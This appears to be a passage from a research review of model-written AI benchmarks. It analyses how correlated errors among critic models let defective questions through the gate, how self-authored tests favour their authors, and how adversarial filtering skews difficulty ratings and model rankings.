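The selected questions came within 0.01 of their target difficulties on average, on the scale from 0 to 1, but this probably overstates the search's accuracy. The search can produce up to 128 versions for one gap, and the estimates used to choose among them also appear to have been used to calculate the reported accuracy. Some of the chosen versions will have come close to the target by luck, and their measured difficulties would probably be further from it on fresh attempts.

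## Which defective questions survive the gate?

A gate rejects some sound questions. It also sometimes admits a question that is defective, or whose author got the answer wrong, because no critic exposes the fault. These false passes are concentrated among the hard questions, where authors make most of their mistakes.

In the three-level example, the author answers 95% of easy questions, 60% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones correctly, and critics catch 95% of the wrong answers. If *r* is the author's chance of being right and *c* the critics' chance of catching a wrong answer, the share of admitted questions with a wrong author's answer is

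(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)]

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All admitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics catch 95% of errors at every level | 0.3% | 3% | 31% | 4% |
| Critics catch only 70% of errors on hard questions | 0.3% | 3% | 73% | 15% |

The overall rate of false passes is only 4%, but two thirds of them are hard questions, which make up just a twelfth of the benchmark. Even good critics can produce this result, because correct answers to hard questions are so rare that passing a small fraction of the wrong ones makes them a large part of what gets through. To bring the share of false passes among hard questions down to 5%, the critics would have to catch 99.4% of the wrong answers.

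Letting the author retry up to five times at the same level gets more hard questions into the benchmark. It also raises the overall share of false passes from 4% to 8%, because each retry gives the critics another chance to miss a defect.

### Seven critics with the same gap

The drop from 95% to 70% doesn't require worse critics. Suppose each of seven critics catches only 35% of wrong answers to hard questions, independently of the others. The chance that all seven miss an error is 0.65⁷, or about 5%, so together they catch 95%.

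Now suppose that every critic misses the same 30% of the errors, because every critic would have made those mistakes itself. Each critic catches half of the other errors, so it still catches 35% overall. But the panel now catches only 69%, and the share of admitted hard questions with wrong answers rises from 31% to 73%.

Better critics of the same kind hardly help. If each one caught 90% of the errors it could detect instead of 50%, its average accuracy would rise from 35% to 63%, but the share of false passes would still be 73%. Adding seven more critics that share the gap would hardly help either. The critics' average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a gate, and it matters more how many of the author's mistakes every critic would repeat.

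### How often models make the same mistake

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choices.

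Using models from different companies has limited benefit. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only about 2 percentage points, while each model's accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. This weakens a gate whose critics are all frontier models, because they are likely to miss the same defects.

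Errors in the answer key may also explain part of that trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct option count as making the same mistake. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of their recorded errors comes from the key.

Multiple-choice questions offer a few wrong answers designed to be tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) included questions with numerical answers as well. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer and subtracted the agreement expected by chance, given that some wrong answers attract models in general. The remaining agreement was typically about 14% of the maximum possible.

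Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They took the models' replies to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' replies together, which indicates shared patterns. After they adjusted for the characters each model used, the pairs with the most shared patterns had an excess agreement of 17%, and the pairs with the fewest had 9%. A benchmark designer could use this measure to choose dissimilar critics, but Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether a panel of dissimilar models catches more errors.

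The most relevant number for a gate is how often a whole panel makes the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families unanimously gave a wrong answer to 6 of the 198 questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The paper counts four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key has 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in other units. This mismatch may be a flaw in the question as much as an error by the models.

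The six errors that the whole panel shared are only 3% of the 198 questions, but they would be a fifth of each model's errors if each model missed 15% of the questions. At that rate, even otherwise perfect critics would let through enough wrong answers to make up 64% of the hard questions in the example.

The same panel was never unanimously wrong on any of 530 mathematics problems. This is encouraging for the three systems, which mostly test mathematics and code, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because models that rarely fail a set of problems have few chances to all be wrong on the same one.

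*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, however, at least one model was right.

That last figure supports the rule in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, where a single critic can eliminate a question. One dissenting model that is right would lose a majority vote, but under this rule it can stop a wrong answer at the gate if it produces a witness that the judges accept. The remaining weakness is that the judges could unanimously reject a correct objection if they all share the author's mistake.

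Correlations can also overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But when an event surprises everyone, all the forecasters err in the same direction, so some of the correlation comes from the events rather than from a shared gap in knowledge.

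### What a wrong answer does after the gate

The damage from a false pass depends on how a system marks the solvers. Suppose the question is sound but the author's answer is wrong:

| System | A solver gives the right answer | A solver repeats the author's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | Succeeds, unless the author attacks the answer and the attack prevails | Succeeds if the author accepts the answer |
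| MathDuels, if the verifier endorses the author's answer | Fails | Succeeds |
| The Token Games | Can't arise | Can't arise |

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking uses the author's answer only to decide whether to admit the question. Marro and colleagues don't compare solvers' answers with it or include it in the prompt that asks the author to review a solver's answer. If a later dispute proves the author's answer wrong, they drop the question and every result on it. An undetected wrong answer can still affect the results indirectly, because the author will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the solvers and accept answers that repeat it. A hard question will therefore look easy if all the models make the same mistake.

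A question with no correct answer has the opposite effect, because its author can find fault with any solver's answer. Solvers are prompted to say so if a question is ill-posed, which gives a second chance to catch such questions.

MathDuels grades solvers against a reference answer, which may be chosen by GPT-5.4, a participating model that also acts as the verifier. Suppose that 14 of 18 equally strong solvers get a problem right, and the other four make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. If the verifier makes that mistake too, MathDuels records 14 failures instead of four. The problem's difficulty rises by about 2.5 logits, or 435 Elo points, so a fairly easy problem appears to be one of the hardest. The cap on credit for problems whose author got the answer wrong doesn't apply, because MathDuels treats the author's answer as correct. If all 18 solvers share the mistake, the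 verifier never sees the problem, because no solver disagrees with the author, and the problem gets the lowest difficulty of all.

Kim and colleagues tested a more extreme version of this arrangement, in which one model's answers served as the key for all the others. This overrated models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct, and underrated stronger models, which lost credit wherever the judge was wrong. The verifier in MathDuels should distort scores less, since it reads the competing solutions before it chooses and is also the strongest solver. But GPT-5.4 is both verifier and contestant, so when it repeats one of its own mistakes as verifier, it gets the point as contestant.

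False passes probably distort the difficulty of single questions much more than the ranking of models. If an author's 30 problems average 1,200 and a false pass raises one of them to 1,700, the average goes up by only 17 points. GPT-5.4 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 151 points as an author and would need about nine such problems to catch up. But a list of the ten hardest problems could be mostly defective ones.

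The Token Games doesn't have this problem, because the puzzle's code defines which answers are right.

### Testing the critics

Marro and colleagues argue that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's criticisms but judged 16% to 99% of the models' own answers correct.

But defective questions pass the gate when its critics miss errors, and the F1 scores suggest that this test hardly measured misses. It shows that the models' objections are usually right, but a critic that noticed only the most obvious errors would also score well on it.

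The published totals allow a rough check on missed errors. GPT-5.4's rates imply that solvers gave between about 1,150 and 1,200 correct answers, depending on whether the rates include the 78 cases in which a solver didn't answer. The system counted 1,226 as correct, which is 2% to 6% more. This suggests few errors went undetected, although missed errors and successful false accusations could partly cancel out. The check also concerns solvers' answers, which face one critic instead of seven.

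Marro and colleagues also checked the surviving answers for contradictions. If two surviving answers to the same question can't both be right, the critics must have missed at least one error. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 such pairs and judged 160 (4.23%) incompatible.

Most of the contradictions involve weak models. GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted those of each of five other models on 9 of 62 questions. These were presumably the same nine questions each time, so roughly 15% of its surviving answers were probably wrong. Among the four frontier models, no pair had a contradiction rate above 0.4%. There were three contradictions in 1,570 comparisons, one between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and each of the other three models, so a single wrong answer by Gemini could account for all of them.

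Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that undetected errors become rarer as the models improve. But contradictions between frontier models will also become rarer if the models increasingly make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 can't show which explanation is right if it makes the same mistake, because it will mark the wrong answer correct and record no error for the critics to find.

Many of the questions also ask for proofs, and a flawed proof of a statement doesn't contradict a sound one, because both reach the same conclusion. For example, one of GPT-4o's questions asks solvers to prove that a certain quotient is a Lie group, a smooth geometric object with a group structure.

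Models may also overlook the same defect in a question. Llama 4 Maverick's published sample question asks for a proof that a subgroup Γ of a group *G* lies in the centre of *G* if and only if a certain representation "descends to a representation of *G*/Γ". This phrase makes sense only if *G*/Γ is a group, which the question doesn't guarantee. If it is one, the question is trivial, because Γ is discrete and *G* is connected, so both sides of the claim hold automatically. A solver that reads the question generously will write a reasonable proof, and critics that read it the same way won't object.

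False passes are probably still uncommon among the frontier models' questions. The published samples resemble textbook exercises, and the same four models scored between 82% and 98% on recent mathematics contests with human-written answer keys. They don't often share mistakes at this level. But both tests would give equally good results for much harder questions where the models did share mistakes.

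### Swapping the verifier

Xu and colleagues tested their verifier by having Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat GPT-5.4's work on 414 problems. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases. When both kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time.

The first figure is weak evidence that the two verifiers recognise the same defects. It means they disagreed about ten problems, and GPT-5.4 excluded only 11 in the whole benchmark. If all 11 were among the 414, a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 in 97.3% of cases. To show that the verifiers recognise the same defects, Xu and colleagues would have to report how many problems both excluded.

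The second figure is better evidence. The verifiers chose different answers on two problems, and Xu and colleagues checked both by hand and found that each model was wrong once. With two more attempts and a majority vote, both models reached the right answer, so the errors were random rather than systematic. Repeating the verification a few times would improve it and take little extra compute.

But Xu and colleagues checked by hand only the problems on which the verifiers chose different answers. If both verifiers chose the same wrong answer on a problem, the test counted it as agreement. This would almost never happen if their errors were independent and occurred at the observed rate of about one in 400, but if the verifiers share errors, the test gives no upper bound on how often it happens. It would have been more informative to have mathematicians check a random sample of the problems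 on which both verifiers agreed.

### Why failed questions deserve suspicion

In benchmarks written by people, too, faulty questions are concentrated among the ones that models fail. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and impossible to get right, and that the best models fail 4% of the sound ones. Then 57% of the questions they fail are faulty. If the models improve until they fail only 1% of the sound questions, that share rises to 84%, even though the number of faulty questions hasn't changed.

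OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 fits this pattern. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, with tests that decide whether a solution works. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI only examined tasks that models often failed. But these 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

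Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the full set of problems, so the figure doesn't show whether the errors were concentrated among the problems that models failed. Epoch had models flag suspicious problems, which is an efficient way to find mistakes but often misses those that the models share with the problem's human author.

A gate run by models has an advantage over these human-written benchmarks because questions are checked before anyone publishes a score. But it too leaves a mix of very hard and faulty questions at the top of the difficulty scale, and the Rasch formula can't separate them. Under its assumptions, a strong enough solver will answer any question correctly, so every failure counts as a sign of difficulty.

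### When stronger solvers stop doing better

As solvers get stronger, their success rate on a hard but sound question keeps rising towards 100%, whereas on a faulty question it often does not. For example, if a question has two reasonable readings and the answer key accepts only one, the success rate levels off at the share of solvers that choose that reading.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a formula that allows for such a ceiling:

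P(success) = *g* + (*u* − *g*) × σ(*a*(*s* − *d*))

As before, *s* is the solver's strength and *d* is the question's difficulty. The chance of success rises from *g*, the rate at which a very weak solver succeeds by guessing, to *u*, the rate for a very strong solver. Zhou and colleagues call *u* the question's feasibility. The parameter *a* controls how steeply the chance rises. With *g* = 0, *u* = 1 and *a* = 1, this is the Rasch formula.

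Two questions can look identical to an average solver and still have very different ceilings:

| Solver strength | Sound question, difficulty 1.4 | Faulty question, difficulty 0, ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 93% | 39% |

A wrong answer key is even easier to detect, because the success rate on the question falls as solvers get stronger. Stronger solvers are more likely to find the true answer and so less likely to match the key.

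Zhou and colleagues estimated these numbers for 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Feasibility was lowest in two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond. The researchers conclude that many of the questions are badly designed, perhaps because they are vague or leave out necessary information.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Zhou and colleagues used only 12 models, four of them deliberately weak, so the ceiling for any one question depends mainly on whether the eight stronger models got it right. Eight results can't distinguish a question that no model will ever answer reliably from one that was too hard for the models of the time. Infeasibility and difficulty also seem hard to separate at the level of whole benchmarks, because ranking the benchmarks from hardest to easiest gives almost the same order as ranking them from least to most feasible, with a correlation of 0.95.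 The feasibility estimates stayed similar when the researchers used only some of the questions, but they kept the same 12 models throughout.

Later results for GPQA are also evidence against widespread errors in its answer key. If the key were often wrong, strong models should often agree on an answer that contradicts it. The panel in *LLMs as a Jury* agreed on such an answer for only 3% of the questions. This doesn't rule out vague questions, because the models may give different answers to those.

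Model-written benchmarks also have few attempts per question, many of them by solvers too weak to reveal a ceiling. Giving each of the strongest solvers 20 or more attempts at the suspicious questions would help. If even these solvers each succeed only about half the time, they may be guessing between two readings of the question. But the average also levels off at 50% when half of the strong solvers always succeed and the rest always fail, and in that case the question may be sound.

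## Do hard ratings reflect general difficulty or particular blind spots?

When a question that looks sound passes the gate and most models in the pool fail it, the Rasch formula gives it a high difficulty, whatever the reason for the failures. The failures can have four main causes, and each leads to a different prediction about a model that hasn't tried the question.

### Four reasons for a high rating

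A question rated hard may be hard for any solver of comparable strength. A plausible example is a problem that GPT-5.2 wrote for MathDuels, which only 11 solvers got right. The task is to count the ways to colour the corners of a twelve-sided figure, four red, four blue and four green, so that neighbours always differ and, going round the figure, each colour is followed by each of the other two exactly twice. Colourings that match after a rotation or reflection count as one, and the answer is 27. The problem needs no specialist knowledge, but a solver has to find a way to count all 486 colourings and then work out which are symmetrical. If the difficulty is general, comparable models outside the pool would fail about as often, and stronger ones less often.

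The question may instead hit a blind spot of the solvers in the pool. In The Token Games, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a function that accepts only letters, runs them as Python code and checks that the result is the same string. Programs that reproduce their own text usually need quotation marks and other symbols, so the puzzle looks impossible. But the function stores its input in a variable called x, so the single letter "x" works. A pool of solvers that all tried the textbook construction would fail, while a model no stronger overall might see the trick immediately. (GPT-4o, the opponent in that round, did fail. But it failed almost 80% of the valid puzzles it received, so this failure doesn't reveal a particular blind spot.)

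A third possibility is that the question relies on a private strength of its author. In 1535, the exact solution of *x*³ + 3*x* = 5 was such a question. It is

*x* = ∛((5 + √29)/2) + ∛((5 − √29)/2) ≈ 1.154

Someone with a general method for cubic equations could solve one exactly in minutes, while other mathematicians, however good, could only approximate the solution. The rating of such a question depends on how many solvers know the method. If 2 of 18 equally strong solvers know it, the question is rated about 2.1 logits, or 360 Elo points, above the solvers. If nine know it, the gap is zero. Trapdoor questions are the extreme case, because the author's private advantage is knowing the answer itself.

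Finally, the author may have made a mistake that the critics share. Suppose a question asks what round(0.5) + round(1.5) + round(2.5) equals in Python. The answer is 4, because Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, but the rule taught in school gives 6. If the author and all the critics apply the school rule, the author's answer of 6 passes the gate. A system that grades solvers against that answer will then mark 4 wrong. Current models probably know Python's rule, but they share other mistakes.

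| Reason for the failures | A new solver of comparable strength | A much stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| General difficulty | Fails about as often | Usually succeeds |
| Blind spot of the pool's solvers | Usually succeeds, unless it has the same blind spot | Usually succeeds, unless it has the same blind spot |
| Private strength of the author | Succeeds if it knows the method | Is more likely to know the method, but may not |
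| Mistake shared by author and critics | Gets no credit for the right answer | Loses credit more often, because it is right more often |

These reasons can also combine. A question may be fairly hard for everyone and harder still for models that lack one technique.

### Which hard questions can't appear

One general argument is that model-written benchmarks can't sample arbitrary hard questions. The authoring models choose the subjects, so a question can appear only if some model thinks to write it. A model can't deliberately target a weakness it doesn't know about, and the feasibility gate removes most questions that their own author can't answer.

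Together, these limits exclude most questions that every model in the pool would fail, which are the ones that would reveal the most about what current models can't do. For example, the five models that attempted Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open conjectures could, as a pool, have supplied answers to only about two of them. MathDuels is slightly more permissive, since it allows the author's answer to be wrong if at least one solver is right. An author can escape this limit by working backwards from an answer, but only for kinds of questions that can be built this way.

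Running the benchmark for longer doesn't fix the problem, because it will never include a kind of question that no model in the pool would both write and answer.

The limits also make it unlikely that authors deliberately target one opponent's blind spots in two of the systems. In MathDuels and Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, authors write their questions before they see any solver's results, and every other model gets the same questions. An author may target what is hard for models in general, but it has no results showing that a particular rival is bad at, for example, counting symmetries. In The Token Games, an author sees how its opponent did on earlier puzzles and could write more like the ones its opponent failed. But it writes only seven puzzles per duel, so it has little evidence of its opponent's weaknesses.

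The argument is strongest against a benchmark with one author. A varied pool of authors covers more subjects, because one model may think of some that another never would. If each of 18 authors independently covered a tenth of the possible subjects, together they would cover about 85% of them. But if they all covered much the same tenth, 18 authors would cover little more than one.

Benchmark designers can also assign topics, as Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and MathDuels do. This prevents a model from writing about only one field, but the model still chooses the questions within each topic. Marro and colleagues publish eight sample questions, including two on topological groups and Lie groups. GPT-4o wrote one and Llama 4 Maverick the other, and both are about dividing a Lie group by a discrete subgroup. The two algebraic geometry samples differ more, with Claude 4.5 Opus's about the singular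 points and genus of the curve *y*³ = *x*⁵ − *x*⁴ and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's about a map between projective planes. Eight samples can't show how often models converge, but the Lie group questions show that models from two companies can choose nearly the same narrow subject within a large field.

The best reply is that a ranking may not need a representative sample. Chess ratings work well even though tournament games don't sample chess positions representatively. This comparison supports the solver rankings, provided that the Rasch formula fits reasonably well, but it doesn't show that the questions at the top of the difficulty scale are the hardest kind there is, or that a model with a high rating has no serious gaps.

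### What authors choose to write about

The Token Games has the most detailed record of authors' preferences. Henniger and Poesia created the topic labels mentioned earlier by giving 39 examples to GPT-5.4 Nano and letting it add its own. It produced 3,607 different labels, 2,918 of which appear on five or fewer puzzles.

Henniger and Poesia identified each author's most distinctive topic by dividing a label's share of that author's puzzles by its share of all puzzles. They considered only labels that applied to at least five of the author's puzzles. The label with the highest ratio was different for each of the 18 authors. GPT-5.5 wrote all the puzzles about elliptic curves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 11 about the lambda calculus, a formal system in which everything, including numbers, is a function. Only Grok 4.20 wrote puzzles about division by zero.

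In the paper's text, these labels were 7.9 to 19.0 times as common in the author's own puzzles as overall, but its table gives a range of 5.9 to 18.0. The table is more plausible because the ratio cannot exceed 18. Each of the 18 authors wrote 714 puzzles, so a label that only one author used would be 18 times as common in that author's puzzles as overall.

These multiples make the authors look more different than they are. The distinctive labels cover only 0.7% to 3.8% of each author's puzzles, and GPT-5.4's label, for rearranging a sequence by slicing it, appears on five. The labels are also very narrow. Grok 4 Fast's "ord-chr" and Qwen3.7 Max's "ascii-ord-mapping" are both about converting characters to numerical codes, so the lack of overlap between authors comes partly from how GPT-5.4 Nano named the topics.

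The common labels are better evidence of real preferences. Gemini 3 Flash used bit manipulation (working directly with a number's binary digits) in 80.7% of its puzzles, compared with 27.4% for all authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used number theory in 61.1% of its puzzles. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 favoured hashing and cryptography.

An author's most common topic has little effect on a solver's rating, because each solver faces all 17 other models equally often. A solver that can't do cryptography would fail the half of GPT-5.5's puzzles that use it, but those are only about 3% of the puzzles the solver receives. The effect on the author's rating could be much larger. If most solvers had this weakness, GPT-5.5 would win about half its rounds against them on cryptography alone.

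The puzzle authors' shared preferences matter more for solvers. Modular arithmetic (remainders after division) appears in 49.0% of all puzzles, so a model that is bad at it will struggle throughout the tournament. Being bad at designing large programs will hardly affect a model's results, because 85% of the puzzles carry a label from mathematics, cryptography or self-reference, and no software engineering topic is among the most common. Henniger and Poesia mention this to show that they are testing reasoning rather than programming. It also shows that 18 authors, free to choose any subject, mostly stayed within a small part of what Python can express.

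### Why some fields look harder

MathDuels assigns fields to the models that write its problems, so the gap in success rates between discrete mathematics (82.5%) and probability and statistics (92.2%) doesn't come from models avoiding a subject. Xu and colleagues warn against using this gap to rank the fields by difficulty, because models write different kinds of problems in each.

Many of the hard discrete problems are short and easy to check, but the solver has to work out how to set up the count. A topology problem is harder to write correctly because it must be consistent with more background theory, but solving it can be fairly direct once the solver recognises which theory applies.

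In probability, the problems often reduce to familiar patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one about the chance that the first king in a shuffled deck comes before the second queen, given that it comes before the first jack. Only the 12 kings, queens and jacks matter. Both events happen when either a king comes first among these cards (chance 1/3) or a queen comes first and a king second (1/3 × 4/11). The total is 5/11. The first king comes before the first jack half the time, so the answer is 5/11 divided by 1/2, or 10/11, which every solver found.

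The easiest and hardest fields differ by about 0.9 logits. Problems written with the full MathDuels procedure were about 1.8 logits harder than those written in one step, so the instructions given to the authors made about twice as much difference as the field did.

### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

If models write about what they know, they should do unusually well on their own tests. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind MathDuels, tested this with machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, and all three models translated every text. In one version of the experiment, an independent program scored the translations, and in the other, the model that wrote the texts did.

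For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations, with 1 as the best rank. They then compared a model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. A negative difference means that the model did better on its own test. The averages below are for translation into English from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo:

| Role of the model that wrote the texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
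|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writes the texts and scores the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Claude's average rank was 1.12 on the test it wrote and scored, but 1.67 on the others. Each model came first on its own test, so a buyer who relied on any one of these tests would have chosen the model that wrote it. Only writing the texts gave a smaller advantage than writing and scoring them, especially for Claude.

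The researchers trace the advantage partly to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, where the models are less fluent, 22.3% of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than their rivals did. To test this explanation, the researchers compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with its 50 most varied. The bias was smaller on the varied texts for all three models. It fell from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to slightly above zero for Claude. The paper describes the effect as more modest for Claude, although its table shows the largest change for that model.

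When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no bias was larger than 0.15. On open-ended chat prompts in English and Korean, the bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 ranks in both languages, though the researchers describe the bias there as near zero.

Models are far more practised at writing English mathematics and Python than Bemba, so repetitive phrasing is probably a minor problem in the three benchmarking systems. A more relevant result is that texts became easier to translate when the model writing them also had to supply a translation. The error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, although Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. A feasibility gate puts similar pressure on models to write easier problems, since it also requires them to supply an answer.

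*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the same bias in mathematics. Seven models each generated a benchmark, and the researchers divided each model's score by the average score on the same test. This ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on MATH, the human-written benchmark. For language understanding, the difference was 0.058.

They then looked for the source of the advantage by changing one ingredient of a test at a time:

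| Source of the advantage | How they isolated it | Effect in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 0.025 |
| Style of writing | Human questions and answers, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 |

The three effects add up to more than the total of 0.103, so they overlap. Wrong answers account for 67% of their sum, the choice of questions for 18% and style for 15%. Most of the advantage therefore came from models repeating their own mistakes and getting credit for them. The choice of questions had a modest effect, since an increase of 0.025 is worth 2 percentage points when the average score is 80%. But these models weren't trying to write questions that others would fail, and a model that is looking for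 hard questions may rely more on strengths that others lack.

In the three systems, no model answers questions it wrote, so none can gain these advantages directly. But a solver that makes the same mistakes as the author may still get credit for them, and one that knows the same techniques will find the author's questions easier.

A benchmark can also favour the whole pool of models that wrote it. Suppose these models are all good at algebra problems with clean symbolic answers and bad at reading diagrams. They will write many algebra problems and few that need diagrams. Excluding each model's own questions doesn't help, because the other models' questions have the same slant. A new model with the opposite strengths would look weaker than it is. The experiments on self-bias don't measure this, since they compare models within one group.

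### Tests that punish the model used to filter them

In older research, models selected hard questions rather than writing them. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, removed questions that a model could easily answer. HellaSwag did the same in 2019 with better models. Other researchers then developed AFLite, a general procedure for filtering datasets this way.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined what such filtering does to a comparison between models. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions. It works as follows:

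1. Train the model chosen as the filter on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every question into a list of numbers that summarises its content.
2. Split the training questions at random, and train a simple classifier on one part to predict the right answer from those numbers. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Calculate how often the classifiers answer each test question correctly, and remove the questions on which their success rate reaches a set threshold.
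4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining questions until a round removes few training questions.

Filtering leaves only the questions that simple classifiers can't answer from the filter model's representation of the text. Phang and colleagues ran this procedure on four datasets, using each of 18 models as the filter, and then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. They trained the tested models separately from those used for filtering.

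Filtering with a stronger model generally left questions that were harder for every model. In the MNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing is right about a third of the time. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. This is good evidence that one model's failures partly reflect general difficulty.

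The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, even excluding the model used as the filter. This was partly noise. On the two sentence datasets, strong filters pushed all the scores into a range of about 35% to 45%, where a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Human annotators had also disagreed about the answers to an unusually large share of the remaining questions, so the comparison depended heavily on the most disputed questions.

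Filtering lowered the filter model's own score the most. Other models also did much worse on the filtered questions if they came from the same pretrained model as the filter.

Selecting questions that a model finds hard also selects for that model's blind spots. Suppose a question's difficulty for a model is the sum of its general difficulty and a quirk that makes it harder or easier for that model alone. If the two vary equally, questions selected because they are 2 logits harder than average for the filter model will be only about 1 logit harder than average in general. The other logit comes from the filter model's quirks, so an equally strong model with different quirks will appear about a full logit stronger. A benchmark that kept only the questions that last year's models failed would therefore seem to show progress even if this year's models were different but no stronger.

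Similar results come from tests in which people write questions while a model tries to answer them. For Adversarial NLI, writers saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly and had an incentive to make it fail. The first models used were BERT and RoBERTa, then among the leading language models. Phang and colleagues found that this dataset and a similar one, AdversarialQA, were harder for every model they tested. They also found signs of an extra penalty for the model the writers had tried to beat. They note that two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion.

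The 2025 experiments on self-bias complement this result by showing that a model tends to do too well on a test it wrote. When questions are selected because a model failed them, that model tends to do too badly. In both cases, the test depends on the particular model used to build it.

### Which quirks average out

The three systems don't discard questions because solvers found them easy, but anyone who later selects the questions rated hardest is filtering by the solvers' failures. One model's blind spot has little effect on a rating when there are many solvers, as long as the others don't share it.

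The simple model of quirks shows how much this helps. Assume again that general difficulty and quirks vary equally, that both follow bell curves and that there is no measurement error. The table gives the share of a question's excess difficulty, meaning how far its rating is above average, that would remain for a comparable solver from outside the pool:

| Solvers behind the rating | If every solver's quirks are separate | If the pool shares half of the variation in quirks |
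|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 88% | 64% |
| 18 | 95% | 65% |

If each solver's quirks are independent, a question that 18 solvers place 2 logits above average difficulty should be about 1.9 logits above average for a solver outside the group. If the solvers share half of the variation due to quirks, the question should be only about 1.3 logits above average for that outside solver, and adding more solvers of the same kind would barely change this.

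In The Token Games, only one opponent attempts each puzzle during a duel, so a failure is weak evidence that the puzzle is hard in general. MathDuels has 18 solvers per question, so a high rating is unlikely to come from one model's blind spot. But given the evidence on shared errors, it could easily come from a blind spot that most of the solvers share, especially in a pool of frontier models.

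## How can one check which it is?

Existing results can't reveal a blind spot that the whole pool shares, because every attempt behind a rating came from a model in that pool. New solvers can reveal one if they are different enough from those models. Other checks search the existing results for narrower blind spots, or test whether the gate admits faulty questions.

### Solvers from outside the pool

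The simplest check uses models that didn't write, attack or answer any of the benchmark's questions. Researchers estimate these models' strengths from other questions, then give them the benchmark questions rated hardest. If the difficulty is general, the models will fail about as often as their strengths predict. If they succeed much more often, the original pool of models probably had a blind spot.

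Classifying single questions this way takes several outsiders. If each outsider has a 20% chance of solving each hard question, three of them will all solve a given question 0.8% of the time. Among 300 such questions, two or three would look like blind spots by luck. Six outsiders would almost never all solve the same question by luck.

Henniger and Poesia ran a version of this check on The Token Games. Outside the duels, they had Qwen3.8 27B, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.4 Nano attempt the valid puzzles, and the three solved 77%, 57% and 81% of them, respectively. For each model that wrote puzzles, they compared the share of its puzzles that each solver failed with the share that opponents had failed in the duels. Across the 18 models that wrote puzzles, the Spearman correlation between the two shares was between 0.87 and 0.98 for each solver, and 0.99 for the average of the three. They conclude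 that the duels measure puzzle difficulty "rather than opponent-specific quirks".

The correlations support the author averages, but those are easy to get right. Opponents failed 64% of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles and under 1% of GPT-4o's, so almost any competent solver would put these two authors in the same order. The averages also give no information about single puzzles. Opponents failed 431 of GPT-5.4's 670 valid puzzles, and Qwen3.8 failed 438. The two sets of failed puzzles could be largely the same or overlap no more than by chance, and the correlation would be 0.99 either way.

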